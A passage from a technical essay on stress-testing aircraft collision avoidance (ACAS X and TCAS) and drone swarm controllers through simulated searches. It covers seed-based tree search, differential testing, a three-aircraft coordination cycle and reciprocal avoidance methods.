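Lee and colleagues ran the search by controlling the seed of the random number generator, which is the source of all randomness in their simulator. Every second, the search supplies a new seed. The simulator uses it to draw the disturbances, advances the simulation, and returns how likely the disturbances were, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

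The same seeds from the same start always produce the same encounter. To return to second 20 of an earlier run, the search resets the simulator and replays the first 20 seeds. It can therefore use the list of seeds in place of the hidden state. Developers can also use the list to replay a failure exactly, including every advisory.

The search controls the simulator by setting its random seed, which is usually easy. It doesn't need the simulator's full state, which would be a lot of work to collect because large simulators consist of many modules, each with its own memory.

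The drawback is that seeds have no meaningful order. Seeds 4711 and 4712 may produce a left turn and a steep climb, so the search can't make a turn slightly steeper by moving to the next seed. It can only record which seeds did well at which moment and try them with different continuations. AdaStress, a later NASA software package documented on JuliaHub, also accepts simulations that let the search draw the random variables directly.

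Being able to set disturbances directly, rather than through random seeds, matters when the aircraft run copies of the same system. A tester who suspects a tie wants to give both aircraft exactly the same disturbances, or none, and random seeds will almost never do this.

### The tree search, step by step

The search stores what it has learned in a tree. The root is the start of the encounter, each branch is a seed, and each node stands for the seeds that lead to it. Lee and colleagues use a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play the board game Go. One round goes as follows:

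1. Reset the simulator and begin at the root.
2. At each node, decide whether to try a new seed or reuse an old one. The program adds a new seed if the number already tried there is below k·N^α, where N is the number of visits to the node.
3. To reuse a seed, pick the one with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n). Q is the average total score of later rewards when the program used this seed, n is how often it has used it, and c sets how much the program explores.
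4. On reaching a node that isn't in the tree yet, add it, and run the rest of the encounter with random seeds.
5. Add up the rewards and update the averages of the seeds on the path.
6. If the total is the best so far, save the whole list of seeds.

There are so many possible seeds that, without the rule in step 2, the program would try a new one on every visit and never learn whether any of them was good. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 4 seeds after 10 visits to a node, 25 after 100 and 177 after 1,000.

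Step 3 favors seeds with high averages but also seeds that have been tried only a few times. Suppose a node has had 100 visits and c is 100, the value used in the study. One seed averages −900 over 50 tries, and another averages −950 over 5. The formula adds about 30 to the first and 96 to the second, giving −870 and −854. The program picks the second seed despite its lower average, because five tries are too few to dismiss it.

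Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds for each two-aircraft encounter and 1,000 for each three-aircraft one, with at most 50 steps per round. The 2015 version instead chose a seed for the first second, then searched again for each following second. The later version builds a single tree and saves the best complete path, which often comes from the random continuation in step 4 and would otherwise be lost.

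In theory the method finds the best path if it runs forever, but in practice it stops and returns the highest-scoring path it has found, whether or not that path contains a failure. If the path contains no failure, the tester can't tell whether the encounter is safe or the search missed a failure.

### Searching over chance or training an outside adversary

Lee and colleagues call the learning program an adversary of the tested system, which could be confused with an outside adversary. The program controls only what the simulation leaves to chance and never takes over an aircraft's collision avoidance. Each aircraft has its own simulated sensors, its own copy of ACAS X and its own pilot, and the copies exchange coordination messages.

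In the experiments, each pilot makes random changes in speed, climb rate and turn rate when there is no advisory. After the first advisory, the pilot continues as intended for five seconds and then does exactly what the advisory requires. Later advisories take effect after three seconds. Turns and speed remain random throughout, because the advisories concern only climbing and descending.

Before the first advisory, the search in effect flies both aircraft, and only the likelihood term keeps it from flying them as a hostile pilot would. After that, the copies of the tested system determine how both aircraft climb and descend, so any later collision happens while both are running that system.

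*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, simulates three ships, only one of which runs the collision avoidance system under test. A learning program steers the other two by choosing intermediate points on their routes. If those two collide with each other, the run ends and doesn't count as a useful result. The tested system responds to only one threat at a time, a weakness its designers knew about, and using two coordinated opponents is a sensible way to exploit it.

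Sitorus and colleagues also note that in earlier work on ships, where a learning program set an outside adversary's accelerations at short, fixed intervals, the adversary could steer continuously at the tested ship or make abrupt manoeuvres that no real crew would make. They therefore require every new route point to bring a ship closer to its destination, and their reward discourages sudden changes of course. Lee and colleagues keep manoeuvres realistic with a model of real traffic. Such a model is harder to obtain, but it can also be used to measure how unusual a manoeuvre is.

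A tester could turn the ship test into a search among copies by installing the collision avoidance system on all three ships, letting the learning program choose only conditions such as wind and current, and counting a collision between any two ships as a failure. The system's weakness, that it handles only one threat at a time, might then matter more or less, because the other ships would also be giving way.

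A test can run many copies of a policy without searching for failures. In *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for drone swarms, ten drones running the same controller all fly to the same point, or each swaps places with the drone opposite. These scripted scenarios bring the copies into conflict and are quick to run. But someone has to think of each one in advance, and the scripts don't include an estimate of how likely each situation is.

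### Which actors to disturb, and what to count

The choice of disturbances determines which failures a search can find. Lee and colleagues disturb both pilots, but they simulate sensors without noise and pilots who always obey after the delay. In this simulation, a crew can manoeuvre against an advisory for at most five seconds. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen descended against its advisory for more than half a minute, so the search could not have reproduced that accident.

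Adding such crews is simple in principle. If, for example, one crew in 20 flies against its advisory, that choice lowers a scenario's base-10 log-likelihood by about 1.3, and the search can weigh it against other unlikely events. Estimating how often crews actually do this is harder. Lee and colleagues mention random pilot responses and random sensor errors as possible extensions. Regular safety evaluations of ACAS X already include sensor noise and altimeter errors, according to the 2015 paper.

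Disturbing only one aircraft can be informative. If the search still finds a failure about as likely as when both are disturbed, disturbances to one aircraft are enough to cause it. If failures appear only when both are disturbed, the tester should look at how the two sets of disturbances interact.

The score also needs a definition of failure. Lee and colleagues count a near mid-air collision between any pair, whichever aircraft made the mistake. That is the right choice for judging how safe the system is, because a collision does the same harm whichever aircraft's advisory was wrong. It is less suited to finding failures that arise because the aircraft run the same policy. The most likely collision may involve one pilot diving towards another aircraft with too little time left for any system to help, in which case the search will keep returning similar paths.

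The method accepts any event that the simulator can detect, so the tester can choose a narrower one:

- for ties, both copies advise the same vertical direction, or both wait, within a few seconds of each other;
- for shared errors, neither copy issues an advisory although the aircraft are about to collide;
- for departures, one copy keeps strengthening its advisory while the other aircraft moves the same way.

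These events can occur in encounters that end safely, so they are easier to find than collisions. The tester then has to check how often they lead to harm. The tester also has to define a joint failure for each copy separately, which can be difficult. If both aircraft climb and collide, neither climb was necessarily a mistake on its own.

### Two errors with one cause

The likelihood term depends on how the simulation combines the disturbances of different aircraft. The simplest approach is to draw them separately and multiply their probabilities. The result can be badly wrong for identical aircraft, because they often share suppliers, maintenance and weather as well as software.

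Suppose 1 aircraft in 1,000 has an altimeter that lags badly, and that one lagging altimeter alone does no harm. A lagging altimeter reads too low during a climb and too high during a descent. If a climbing aircraft and a descending one converge and both altimeters lag, the reported altitudes are further apart than the real ones, so both computers warn too late.

If the two faults are independent, both occur together in

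1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

encounters. Now suppose that some altimeters come from a faulty batch, and that both aircraft carry one from this batch in 1 encounter out of 10,000. The two faults then occur together at least that often, which is 100 times the independent estimate. Each altimeter on its own still fails 1 time in 1,000, so a tester who checks the altimeters one by one would notice nothing unusual.

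The error changes the result of the search. Suppose the only other way a collision can happen is for one pilot to dive suddenly, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

| Failure | Score, assuming independence | Score with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both altimeters lag | −6 | −4 |
| One pilot dives | −5 | −5 |

A search that assumes independence returns the dive but not the altimeters, although the altimeters are ten times more likely to cause a collision.

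The remedy is to model the common cause as a separate disturbance. The simulation first draws whether the two altimeters share a faulty batch, then draws each altimeter's fault given the result. The search therefore counts the low probability of a bad batch only once, even when it leads to both faults.

The tester seldom knows how common such a cause is, but running the search with several assumed frequencies still helps. In this example, the altimeter scenario becomes more likely than the dive once the common cause is more frequent than about 1 in 100,000, so the tester only needs to know whether the true frequency is above or below that figure.

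Some causes of error shared by both aircraft are not dangerous. Unusual air pressure that raises both reported altitudes by 300 feet leaves the difference between them unchanged, and collision avoidance uses that difference. A lag in reported altitude is worse when one aircraft is climbing and the other is descending, because the same lag makes the first altitude read too low and the second too high.

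It isn't clear how far this affects the published searches. The sensors had no errors that could be correlated. The pilots' manoeuvres came from a model fitted to pairs of aircraft, but Lee and colleagues don't specify whether their simulator draws the two pilots' commands jointly each second. Two crews under the same controller may well turn at the same time, and independent draws would give that too low a probability.

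The opposite mistake can happen by accident. If a programmer starts both copies' noise generators with the same seed, both copies receive identical noise, and the simulation has a perfect common cause.

### From one path to many

A search for the most likely failure may return the same type of failure repeatedly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to generate a range of failures. Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, learn to turn random noise into samples that resemble their training data. In this paper, the samples are failures of a self-driving car that meets one other vehicle at a four-way junction, and the aim is to show the different ways the system fails. Testing copies of one policy with this method would require both vehicles to run that policy and the model to generate disturbances for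 both.

Subset simulation, unlike either of these approaches, gives a failure rate. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving systems, recommends it for rare but realistic situations. The method splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose one encounter in ten comes within 3,000 feet, one in ten of those comes within 2,000 feet, and so on through six levels, the last being a collision. The probability of a collision is then (1/10)^6, or 1 in a million. At 1,000 simulations per level, the estimate takes 6,000. Plain random sampling would need about ten million simulations to produce ten collisions.

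At each level, the program makes small random changes to the encounters that came close and keeps those that remain within the limit, in proportions that match the traffic model. Practitioners told the reviewers that similar techniques are already in use and are limited mainly by the number of variables in a scenario. Each additional copy adds variables. If each pilot has three random commands per second, a 50-second encounter has 300 random numbers with two aircraft and 450 with three.

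A tree search also starts from nothing for every new encounter. The ship-testing method by Sitorus and colleagues avoids this by training a neural network with a memory on many different starting situations, so that it can find failures in new ones without a fresh search. They then used the trained network against a different version of the collision avoidance system. Reusing the network this way would suit a fleet operator who updates the software every few weeks, although an update changes every copy at once and may make the network's earlier training less relevant.

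### Two simulations with the same seeds

To find cases where a new system fails but an old one does not, a simple method is to search for failures of the new system and then replay the same disturbances with the old one. Because the search ignores the old system, most of the disturbances it finds may make both fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, instead search both systems at once.

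The search runs two simulations side by side. Both aircraft carry ACAS X in one simulation and TCAS in the other. Everything else is identical, and the search sends the same seed to both simulations once per second. As long as the two systems act alike, the pilots in both simulations make the same manoeuvres. Once the advisories differ, the aircraft are in different situations, and the same seed can produce different disturbances.

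Write 1 for the simulation with the tested system and 2 for the one with the baseline. The reward is the sum of these terms:

- +R if simulation 1 ends in a failure, otherwise −d₁;
- −R if simulation 2 ends in a failure, otherwise +d₂;
- log p₁ + log p₂ for every second before the end.

The search therefore drives simulation 1 towards a collision and simulation 2 away from one. The bonus R has to be large here too. If the aircraft miss by 100 feet in simulation 1 and by 3,000 feet in simulation 2, the difference between those distances alone adds 2,900 points. A true failure in simulation 1 with a 500-foot miss in simulation 2 scores R + 500, so it ranks higher only if R is above 2,400.

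The tree search works unchanged because the two simulations together behave like a single simulator that accepts seeds. Lee and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds per encounter for this comparison.

Software engineers have long used a broader form of this idea. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes differential testing as giving several versions of a program the same inputs and treating any difference in their outputs as a possible bug. For collision avoidance, this would flag far too much, because ACAS X deliberately warns later than TCAS in many encounters and most of these differences are harmless. Comparing final outcomes filters out the harmless differences.

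### Replacing one copy and replaying the failure

The same technique could test whether a collision happened because the aircraft ran the same policy. The tester would take a failure between two copies, replace one of them with a different system, and replay the same seeds. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a failure found by a search. Lee and colleagues replaced the system on both aircraft at once. The closest example is the junction test by Cavaleri and colleagues, in which a self-driving car avoided a scripted vehicle but collided with another self-driving one.

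TCAS and ACAS X are well suited to comparing encounters where both aircraft run the same system with encounters where they run different ones, because the two systems' inputs and outputs have the same format. The tester would run the same encounter three times, once with ACAS X on both aircraft, once with ACAS X on aircraft 1 and TCAS on aircraft 2, and once with the two systems swapped.

| ACAS X on both | On aircraft 1 only | On aircraft 2 only | Likely explanation |
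|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Safe | Safe | The collision needs both copies |
| Collision | Collision | Safe | Aircraft 1's copy makes a mistake that its partner can't repair |
| Collision | Safe | Collision | Aircraft 2's copy makes such a mistake |
| Collision | Collision | Collision | Changing one partner doesn't help |

A collision that happens only when both aircraft run the same system may be a tie, as when two drones both turn north, or a shared error that a different system would have caught. The tester can tell which by rerunning the encounter with collision avoidance removed from one aircraft, so that it follows its pilot's intended path. If the remaining copy avoids it, that copy's action was sound and the problem was the combination. If they still collide, the copy was making a mistake all along. The tester should then repeat the run with the roles swapped, since the two aircraft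 see the encounter differently.

The search selects disturbances that make two copies collide, often by a narrow margin. Almost any change might then prevent the collision, even one unrelated to both aircraft running the same system, such as a pilot climbing one second later. A single safe replay with TCAS on one aircraft is therefore only weak evidence that the shared system caused the collision.

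To find out whether a collision depends on both aircraft running the same policy, the tester needs to compare two copies with a mixed pair, in which one copy is replaced by a different policy. One option is to replay the encounter 100 times with each pair, making small random changes to the disturbances. If the two copies collide in 60 replays and the mixed pair in 5, running the same policy probably matters. If the two copies collide in only 6, the original failure was a fluke of timing, and the comparison with the mixed pair doesn't show whether running the same policy matters.

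If both aircraft draw random numbers from one generator, replacing one copy of the system can change how many numbers its aircraft uses, and so change which numbers the other aircraft gets. Giving each pilot and each sensor a separate generator prevents this. The encounter will still develop differently after the first advisory that changes, which is another reason to run many replays.

Replacing the whole system also changes many things at once. TCAS may avoid the collision because it warns earlier or estimates climb rates differently, neither of which has to do with breaking a tie. A smaller change makes the cause easier to identify. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for such changes in single systems, such as a car on an obstructed track. Its method starts from a failed run, tries to reproduce the failure in similar runs,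 and then tries to find the smallest change that avoids it, using only a simulator.

With two copies, the smallest changes a tester can make do not alter the policy. The tester could start one copy's calculations half a second later, exchange the two aircraft's transponder addresses, or add 25 feet to one reported altitude. If a change like this reliably prevents the collision but equal changes to both aircraft do not, the likely cause is a tie that the software failed to break.

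## What the search found in two- and three-aircraft encounters

Lee and colleagues ran the search on 100 encounters between two aircraft and 100 between three, with the same ACAS X prototype on every aircraft. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the two-aircraft encounters and 25 of the three-aircraft ones. Most of these involved bad timing or aggressive flying, but one kind, found only with three aircraft, was caused by how the copies coordinate.

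### Find rates are not risks

The search reached a failure within 2,000 attempts from 18% of starting situations. The risk, meaning the share of encounters that end in failure when chance alone decides what the pilots do, is far lower. Lee and colleagues reproduce figures from Lincoln Laboratory's random simulations, in which a later prototype had a near mid-air collision about once in 5,700 encounters, or about a thousandth of the search's 18% rate.

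Most of the gap arises because the search chooses the disturbances instead of sampling them at random, and because the starting situations make a conflict likely. The search also found failures in more of the encounters when it had more computing time, so a tester with a faster computer would report a higher find rate for the same software.

The find rates for two and three aircraft can't be compared, because with three aircraft the search had half as many attempts per encounter and every start aimed the aircraft at the same point. The difference between 18 and 25 could also be chance, since there were only 100 encounters of each kind.

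Lee and colleagues compared the tree search with plain random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. Random sampling found no failures at any of the time limits they tried, as expected if failures are rare from each start. If one random run in a million ends in a failure, 2,000 random runs will find one only 1 time in 500. The tree search does better because it returns to the openings that led close to a failure and tries new continuations.

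Plain random sampling is a weak baseline. Engineers also use importance sampling and the cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts the sampling towards dangerous cases. Lee and colleagues mention both methods but did not include them in the comparison, and they did not repeat the comparison with three aircraft.

### Crossing before the pilots react

In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the delay before a pilot responded to an advisory. In one example, aircraft 1 was the higher of the two when ACAS X issued it a climb advisory. The aircraft crossed during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so aircraft 1 began its climb from below aircraft 2. ACAS X later reversed the advisory, but the pilot needed another three seconds to respond, and the aircraft came too close 36 seconds into the encounter.

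The advisory was right when ACAS X issued it but wrong by the time the pilot obeyed. The failure also happened partly because the aircraft were turning towards each other, which left less time, and because aircraft 1 had changed its vertical speed twice just before the advisory. Lee and colleagues say that failures with a single cause were rare.

An aircraft without collision avoidance could have crossed aircraft 1's altitude in the same five seconds, so this failure may not need two copies. But a second copy changes when, and for how long, the aircraft are close in altitude. Suppose aircraft 1 is 200 feet below aircraft 2 when both pilots respond. Aircraft 1 climbs and aircraft 2 descends, each at 25 feet per second. Ignoring the time they take to reach that speed, they are within 100 feet of each other vertically from second 2 to second 6. If aircraft 2 has no collision avoidance and stays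 level, they are within 100 feet from second 4 to second 12.

With two copies, the dangerous period starts sooner and lasts half as long. The same crossing could therefore end in a near mid-air collision with two copies but not with one, or the reverse, depending on when the aircraft pass each other horizontally. A tester would have to replay the encounter with one copy replaced to find out whether the second copy changed the outcome.

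Lee and colleagues describe three other groups of two-aircraft failures, in which the partner's software seems to matter less:

- **Fast turns and descents.** In one encounter, aircraft 2 turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while aircraft 1 descended steeply. By the end they were almost head-on, and ACAS X did not attempt a reversal.
- **Brief manoeuvres against the advisory.** A pilot flew the wrong way during the response delay and then complied. ACAS X resolved most encounters of this kind, and a failure usually needed a very aggressive manoeuvre.
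- **Sudden dives or climbs.** Two aircraft were about to pass each other safely at different altitudes when one of them accelerated towards the other. With the pilots' delays, there was no time left for any advisory to work.

ACAS X could avoid the sudden dives by warning earlier, but it would then also warn in many encounters that end safely. Lee and colleagues leave that choice to the designers and consider such dives too rare to justify many more alerts.

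These three groups resemble the hard situations in which separately written programs fail together. A second copy gives little protection because it gets the same late warning and its pilot has the same delay. In none of the failures in these groups did both units advise the same direction, a conflict that the coordination messages are meant to prevent.

### Three aircraft that all hold level

In some of the three-aircraft failures, ACAS X gave every aircraft the same special advisory for encounters with multiple threats, instructing them all to fly at the same vertical rate. The pilots complied, and the aircraft kept closing horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. In the published example, they had a near mid-air collision after 38 seconds.

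The failures come from the coordination messages, which set directions separately for each pair of aircraft. An aircraft in an encounter with two others can therefore receive "do not climb" from one and "do not descend" from the other. Normally it holds level while the others pass above and below it. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they all held level.

Lee and colleagues explain this in words but do not say how many ways it can happen, so the count here is a reconstruction from their description. Three aircraft, A, B and C, form three pairs, and each pair can be settled in two ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. The table shows which aircraft goes up in each pair.

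| A and B | B and C | A and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | B in the middle |
| A | B | C | All three blocked |
| A | C | A | C in the middle |
| A | C | C | A in the middle |
| B | B | A | A in the middle |
| B | B | C | C in the middle |
| B | C | A | All three blocked |
| B | C | C | B in the middle |

Six of the eight assignments put one aircraft on top, one in the middle and one at the bottom. The other two form a cycle. In the second row, A should pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each aircraft then has one partner that forbids it to climb and another that forbids it to descend.

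The three copies are tied, even though each pair has broken its own tie correctly. Each aircraft has one partner above it and one below, so all three copies respond in the same way. By the symmetry argument for deterministic copies, they will keep doing so until some difference between them affects their decisions.

An aircraft cannot tell from the messages it receives whether it is in a cycle. In the first two rows of the table, B receives the same messages, "do not climb" from A and "do not descend" from C. B should hold level in the first row, where A and C will move out of the way, but not in the second, where they will not. The rows differ in how A and C have coordinated with each other, which B cannot learn from its messages.

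### Why the real frequency is not 2 in 8

Real pairs don't choose their directions by independent fair coin tosses, which would produce cycles with a frequency of two in eight. For example, if three aircraft fly level at clearly different altitudes and every pair sends its higher aircraft up, a cycle is impossible because the altitudes already put the aircraft in order.

A cycle can arise when the pairs meet at different times. Suppose B is level at 10,100 feet and C at 10,000. A descends at 25 feet per second, passing B at 10,200 feet and C ten seconds later at 9,950. A is above B when they meet, B is above C, and C is above A when they meet. A system that evaluates each pair at its own closest point could therefore produce a cycle even if every sensor and calculation is correct. Cycles are also possible when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, since small differences in timing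 may then determine the directions.

In the simulated encounters, all three aircraft also head for the same point, so every pair is in conflict at once. Their altitudes, speeds and climb rates come from a uniform distribution, not from recorded traffic. The search selects the paths that end in a failure. The published results don't include the number of cycles among the 25 failures.

The conditions for a cycle are rare in real traffic. Billingsley and colleagues counted about one encounter with three or more aircraft for every hundred with two. Their count included any encounter in which one aircraft was in conflict with two others at times no more than ten seconds apart. A cycle also requires the other two to be in conflict with each other. All three aircraft must carry collision avoidance as well, which was not usually the case in those data.

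The simulations by Billingsley and colleagues could not have revealed the fault, because a cycle needs messages between all three pairs of aircraft and their simulator could run TCAS on at most two aircraft at a time.

The published cycle had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, which suggests that it did not need very unusual flying. Another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft had too little room between an aircraft below and one descending from above, had a density of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. But such comparisons between encounters are unreliable. Lee and colleagues report the highest density, 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, for an encounter in which one aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, which they call very rare. That encounter probably began in an unusual state, and the density does not include the probability of the starting state.

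The problem would grow with more aircraft if the pairs acted independently. Four aircraft form six pairs, which gives 64 possible assignments. Only 24 of these put all four aircraft in a consistent order, and the other 40 each contain at least one cycle.

### What happened to the coordination fault

Lee and colleagues took their results to the ACAS X developers and learned that the fault was already known. Rediscovering it was still a useful check of the method, because it showed that a search over pilots' movements can find a failure that exists only when several aircraft run the same system. The search also gave the developers an encounter they could replay second by second.

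The 2018 article says that the teams working on TCAS and ACAS X were addressing the fault but does not explain how. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes coordination between pairs of aircraft and the rules for encounters with several threats, but does not mention the fault. Neither source establishes whether the version of ACAS X now in service can still produce a cycle.

Any repair has to work with the TCAS units already flying. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X uses the same coordination scheme as TCAS for this reason. Under that scheme, the aircraft with the lower address in each pair chooses whether to pass above or below the other, so the address rule cannot prevent a cycle. If A has the lowest address and C the highest, A may choose to pass above B and below C, while B chooses to pass above C.

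Always having the aircraft with the lower address climb would prevent cycles, because addresses are ordered. But it would sometimes send the lower aircraft up through the altitude of the higher one, which collision avoidance systems try to avoid.

*Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) offers some evidence on priorities of this kind. It examines DAIDALUS, software that helps drones keep clear of other traffic. DAIDALUS has no explicit coordination, so two aircraft can choose the same direction. Priorities based on identity numbers let the study's implementation disregard downward advisories, with acceptable results. However, most of the scenarios involved only horizontal manoeuvres at a single altitude, and the paper describes encounters between several aircraft as still problematic without coordination.

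Another option is to detect the cycle from the aircraft's movements. An aircraft that holds level in the middle should see one partner climb and the other descend. If neither does after several seconds, it is probably in a cycle. Changing the direction of any one of the three pairs is enough to restore an order. The copies would still need a rule for choosing which pair to change, since three copies that all change at once could form the opposite cycle. The pilots' delays would also use up much of the remaining time.

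### ACAS X against TCAS, and the reverse

Lee and colleagues also ran the paired search on two-aircraft encounters. They searched 2,700 encounters for failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoids and 2,700 for the reverse, and kept the ten best paths from each encounter.

| | ACAS X tested, TCAS as baseline | TCAS tested, ACAS X as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
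| Paths with a near mid-air collision | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters that produced them | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues stress that the search found 39% more failing paths for TCAS. Comparing the number of encounters is better, because several of the ten paths from one encounter may be small variations on a single failure. If both directions were equally likely to produce a failure, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

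The counts support ACAS X only modestly, but they agree with the random simulations. ACAS X had about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS on nearly six million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, about 17% fewer on another set of encounters, and 54% fewer on a third.

The search is most useful for explaining how each system fails. ACAS X warns later, which roughly halved the number of alerts in one set of about 293,000 encounters, but this can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one failure, one aircraft was climbing and the other descending towards it, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they couldn't do so in time and crossed in altitude. It then issued stronger advisories in the same directions as before, which brought the aircraft back together. In the matching simulation, TCAS issued no resolution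 advisory and the aircraft passed safely.

ACAS X's advisories helped cause that near mid-air collision, and both aircraft were following them. In other cases, TCAS succeeded because it warned earlier. One pair of aircraft first flew apart and then turned tightly towards each other, and ACAS X issued its advisories only nine seconds before the failure. Lee and colleagues doubt whether aircraft could normally get into that encounter's starting position.

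Of the TCAS failures, the clearest sign of copies reacting badly to each other is an encounter in which two aircraft crossed in altitude three times. They approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed. Following those advisories brought them closer in altitude, so TCAS reversed both advisories. By the time the pilots responded, the aircraft had crossed again and the reversed advisories were wrong too. They crossed a third time and had a near mid-air collision after 40 seconds.

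The robots that swerve, turn back and swerve again fail in much the same way. In both cases, each correction takes effect after the situation has changed. In the aircraft encounter, the pilots' delay keeps the pattern going. A change in one aircraft's vertical speed at 17 seconds, immediately before the first advisories, may have started it. In the matching simulation, ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and kept them, and the aircraft passed safely.

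Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain much of the difference. Both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from successive altitude reports in steps of 25 feet, but ACAS X uses a method with smaller errors and less lag. The comparison replaced both units at once and changed the tracking as well as the advisories, so it is hard to say how much the failure depends on both aircraft running TCAS.

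A second TCAS failure followed a similar pattern. Two aircraft descending at different speeds crossed in altitude and began to separate, but TCAS then advised them to cross again. It then reversed the advisories, and they crossed a third time. Since this encounter and the head-on one began differently and had different geometries, the problem seems to lie in TCAS's timing and reversals rather than in one particular arrangement of aircraft.

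### What the simulations left out

All of these results concern prototypes. The searches that looked only for ACAS X failures used an older version than the paired search. The paired search ran only with two aircraft, so it could not show whether the newer version still produced three-way cycles. Lee and colleagues passed their findings to the developers, and RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. A failure they found may therefore be absent from the version airlines use.

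The simulated sensors had no noise, so the searches could not find any failures caused by errors in measured altitude or in the estimated bearing of the other aircraft. Such errors could also change how often the three-way cycle occurs. They might break a near-tie by making one aircraft appear higher, or create a cycle among aircraft whose true altitudes are in a clear order.

The searches assume that pilots always obey their advisories after a delay, which rules out cases like Überlingen, where a crew flew against its advisory. Doing so usually makes a two-aircraft encounter more dangerous, so the searches probably miss many two-aircraft failures. In the three-way cycle, however, a single pilot who ignored the instruction to hold level and climbed away could save all three aircraft, so the searches may make the cycle look more certain to end badly than it is. Pilots who can see the other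 aircraft might also turn away, which the simulated pilots never do deliberately.

Newer work has applied adaptive stress testing to other vehicles without repeating this test of several copies. Sitorus and colleagues treat the 2018 study as the leading example of the method, but their ship simulations put the tested system on only one ship. They therefore can't produce a failure like the three-way cycle, which requires every vehicle to follow the same rules.

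## Drone swarms that share one controller

Every vehicle in a drone swarm normally runs the policy under test, unlike in the ship simulations. The drones also fly close together for the whole mission, so they constantly react to each other, while the collision avoidance systems of two airliners rarely have to act. Swarm designers therefore encountered ties and overreactions early and have published many remedies.

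### How a swarm member steers

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes the loop that each drone in a typical swarm repeats. The drone reads its sensors to find its position and velocity, sends them to the other members by radio, compares them with the values it receives, and computes its own command without instructions from any other member.

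The command is a sum of velocities, one for each rule:

v = v_goal + v_separation + v_cohesion + v_alignment + v_obstacle

The goal term directs each drone towards its destination. Separation pushes the drone away from neighbours that are too close, cohesion pulls it towards neighbours that are too far away, and alignment matches its velocity to theirs. The obstacle term steers it around obstacles such as buildings. These terms often point in different directions, so engineers give each a weight and adjust the weights until the swarm flies well.

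Yao and colleagues write that the main reason to avoid a central controller is that the whole swarm would fail if the controller did. Running the same program on every drone is convenient because any drone can replace any other and engineers have only one set of weights to adjust, but a badly chosen weight is then wrong in every drone.

### Whole corrections and half corrections

The robots that swerve, turn back and swerve again use velocity obstacles, a method that *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) traces to Fiorini and Shiller in 1998. Each robot finds the velocities that would avoid a collision if the other robot held its course, then picks the one closest to its preferred velocity.

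Suppose two robots meet head-on, and to miss each other they must move apart sideways at a combined 1 metre per second. Write a and b for the speeds at which they move to their own right. The shortfall is 1 − a − b. With velocity obstacles, a robot makes up the whole shortfall itself:

a′ = a + (1 − a − b)

The other robot does the same with b. Both start at zero, so both jump to 1. Their combined speed of 2 is more than they need, so both return to flying straight, and the cycle starts again.

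Van den Berg and colleagues published reciprocal velocity obstacles in 2008 to stop this oscillation. Each robot makes only half of the correction:

a′ = a + (1 − a − b)/2

| Cycle | Each robot, whole correction | Combined | Each robot, half correction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Their later method, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), turns this into a guarantee for two robots moving in any direction. It computes the smallest change u in the robots' relative velocity that avoids a collision for the next few seconds. Each robot must change its velocity by at least half of u, one in the direction of u and the other in the opposite direction, so their relative velocity changes by at least u.

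Both robots compute the velocity change u from the same positions and velocities, so they get the same answer with opposite signs and agree on which side to pass. If they meet exactly head-on, left and right are equally good, and the code needs a fixed preference for one side. With several neighbours, each neighbour rules out some velocities, and the robot picks the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one.

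The guarantee holds only if the other robot makes its half of the correction. If the other robot flies straight on instead, the result is usually harmless, as in the quadrotor case described earlier. But if it keeps steering further into the first robot's path, by 0.1 metres per second each cycle, the shortfall settles at 0.2 metres per second, twice what it would be if the first robot made whole corrections.

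A partner with a similar program but the opposite preference is worse. Suppose one robot passes on the right and the other on the left. In the first cycle, one moves to its right at 0.5 metres per second and the other moves to its left at the same speed. Over the ground they move in the same direction, like the two drones that both turned north, so they still do not separate. Each then adds another 0.5 metres per second. They drift sideways faster and faster and stay on a collision course until some small difference between them ends the symmetry. The half correction therefore requires a partner that computes the same correction, not just one that tries to avoid a collision.

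### Why robots in symmetric layouts stop

Robots that avoid every collision can still get stuck. Grover and colleagues analyse a widely used type of controller, the control barrier function, which limits how fast two robots may approach each other. Write D for the distance between them, D_s for the smallest safe distance and γ for a setting that determines how late they brake. The closing speed may be at most

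γ(D² − D_s²)/2D

and each robot is responsible for half of the limit. Otherwise, each heads straight for its goal.

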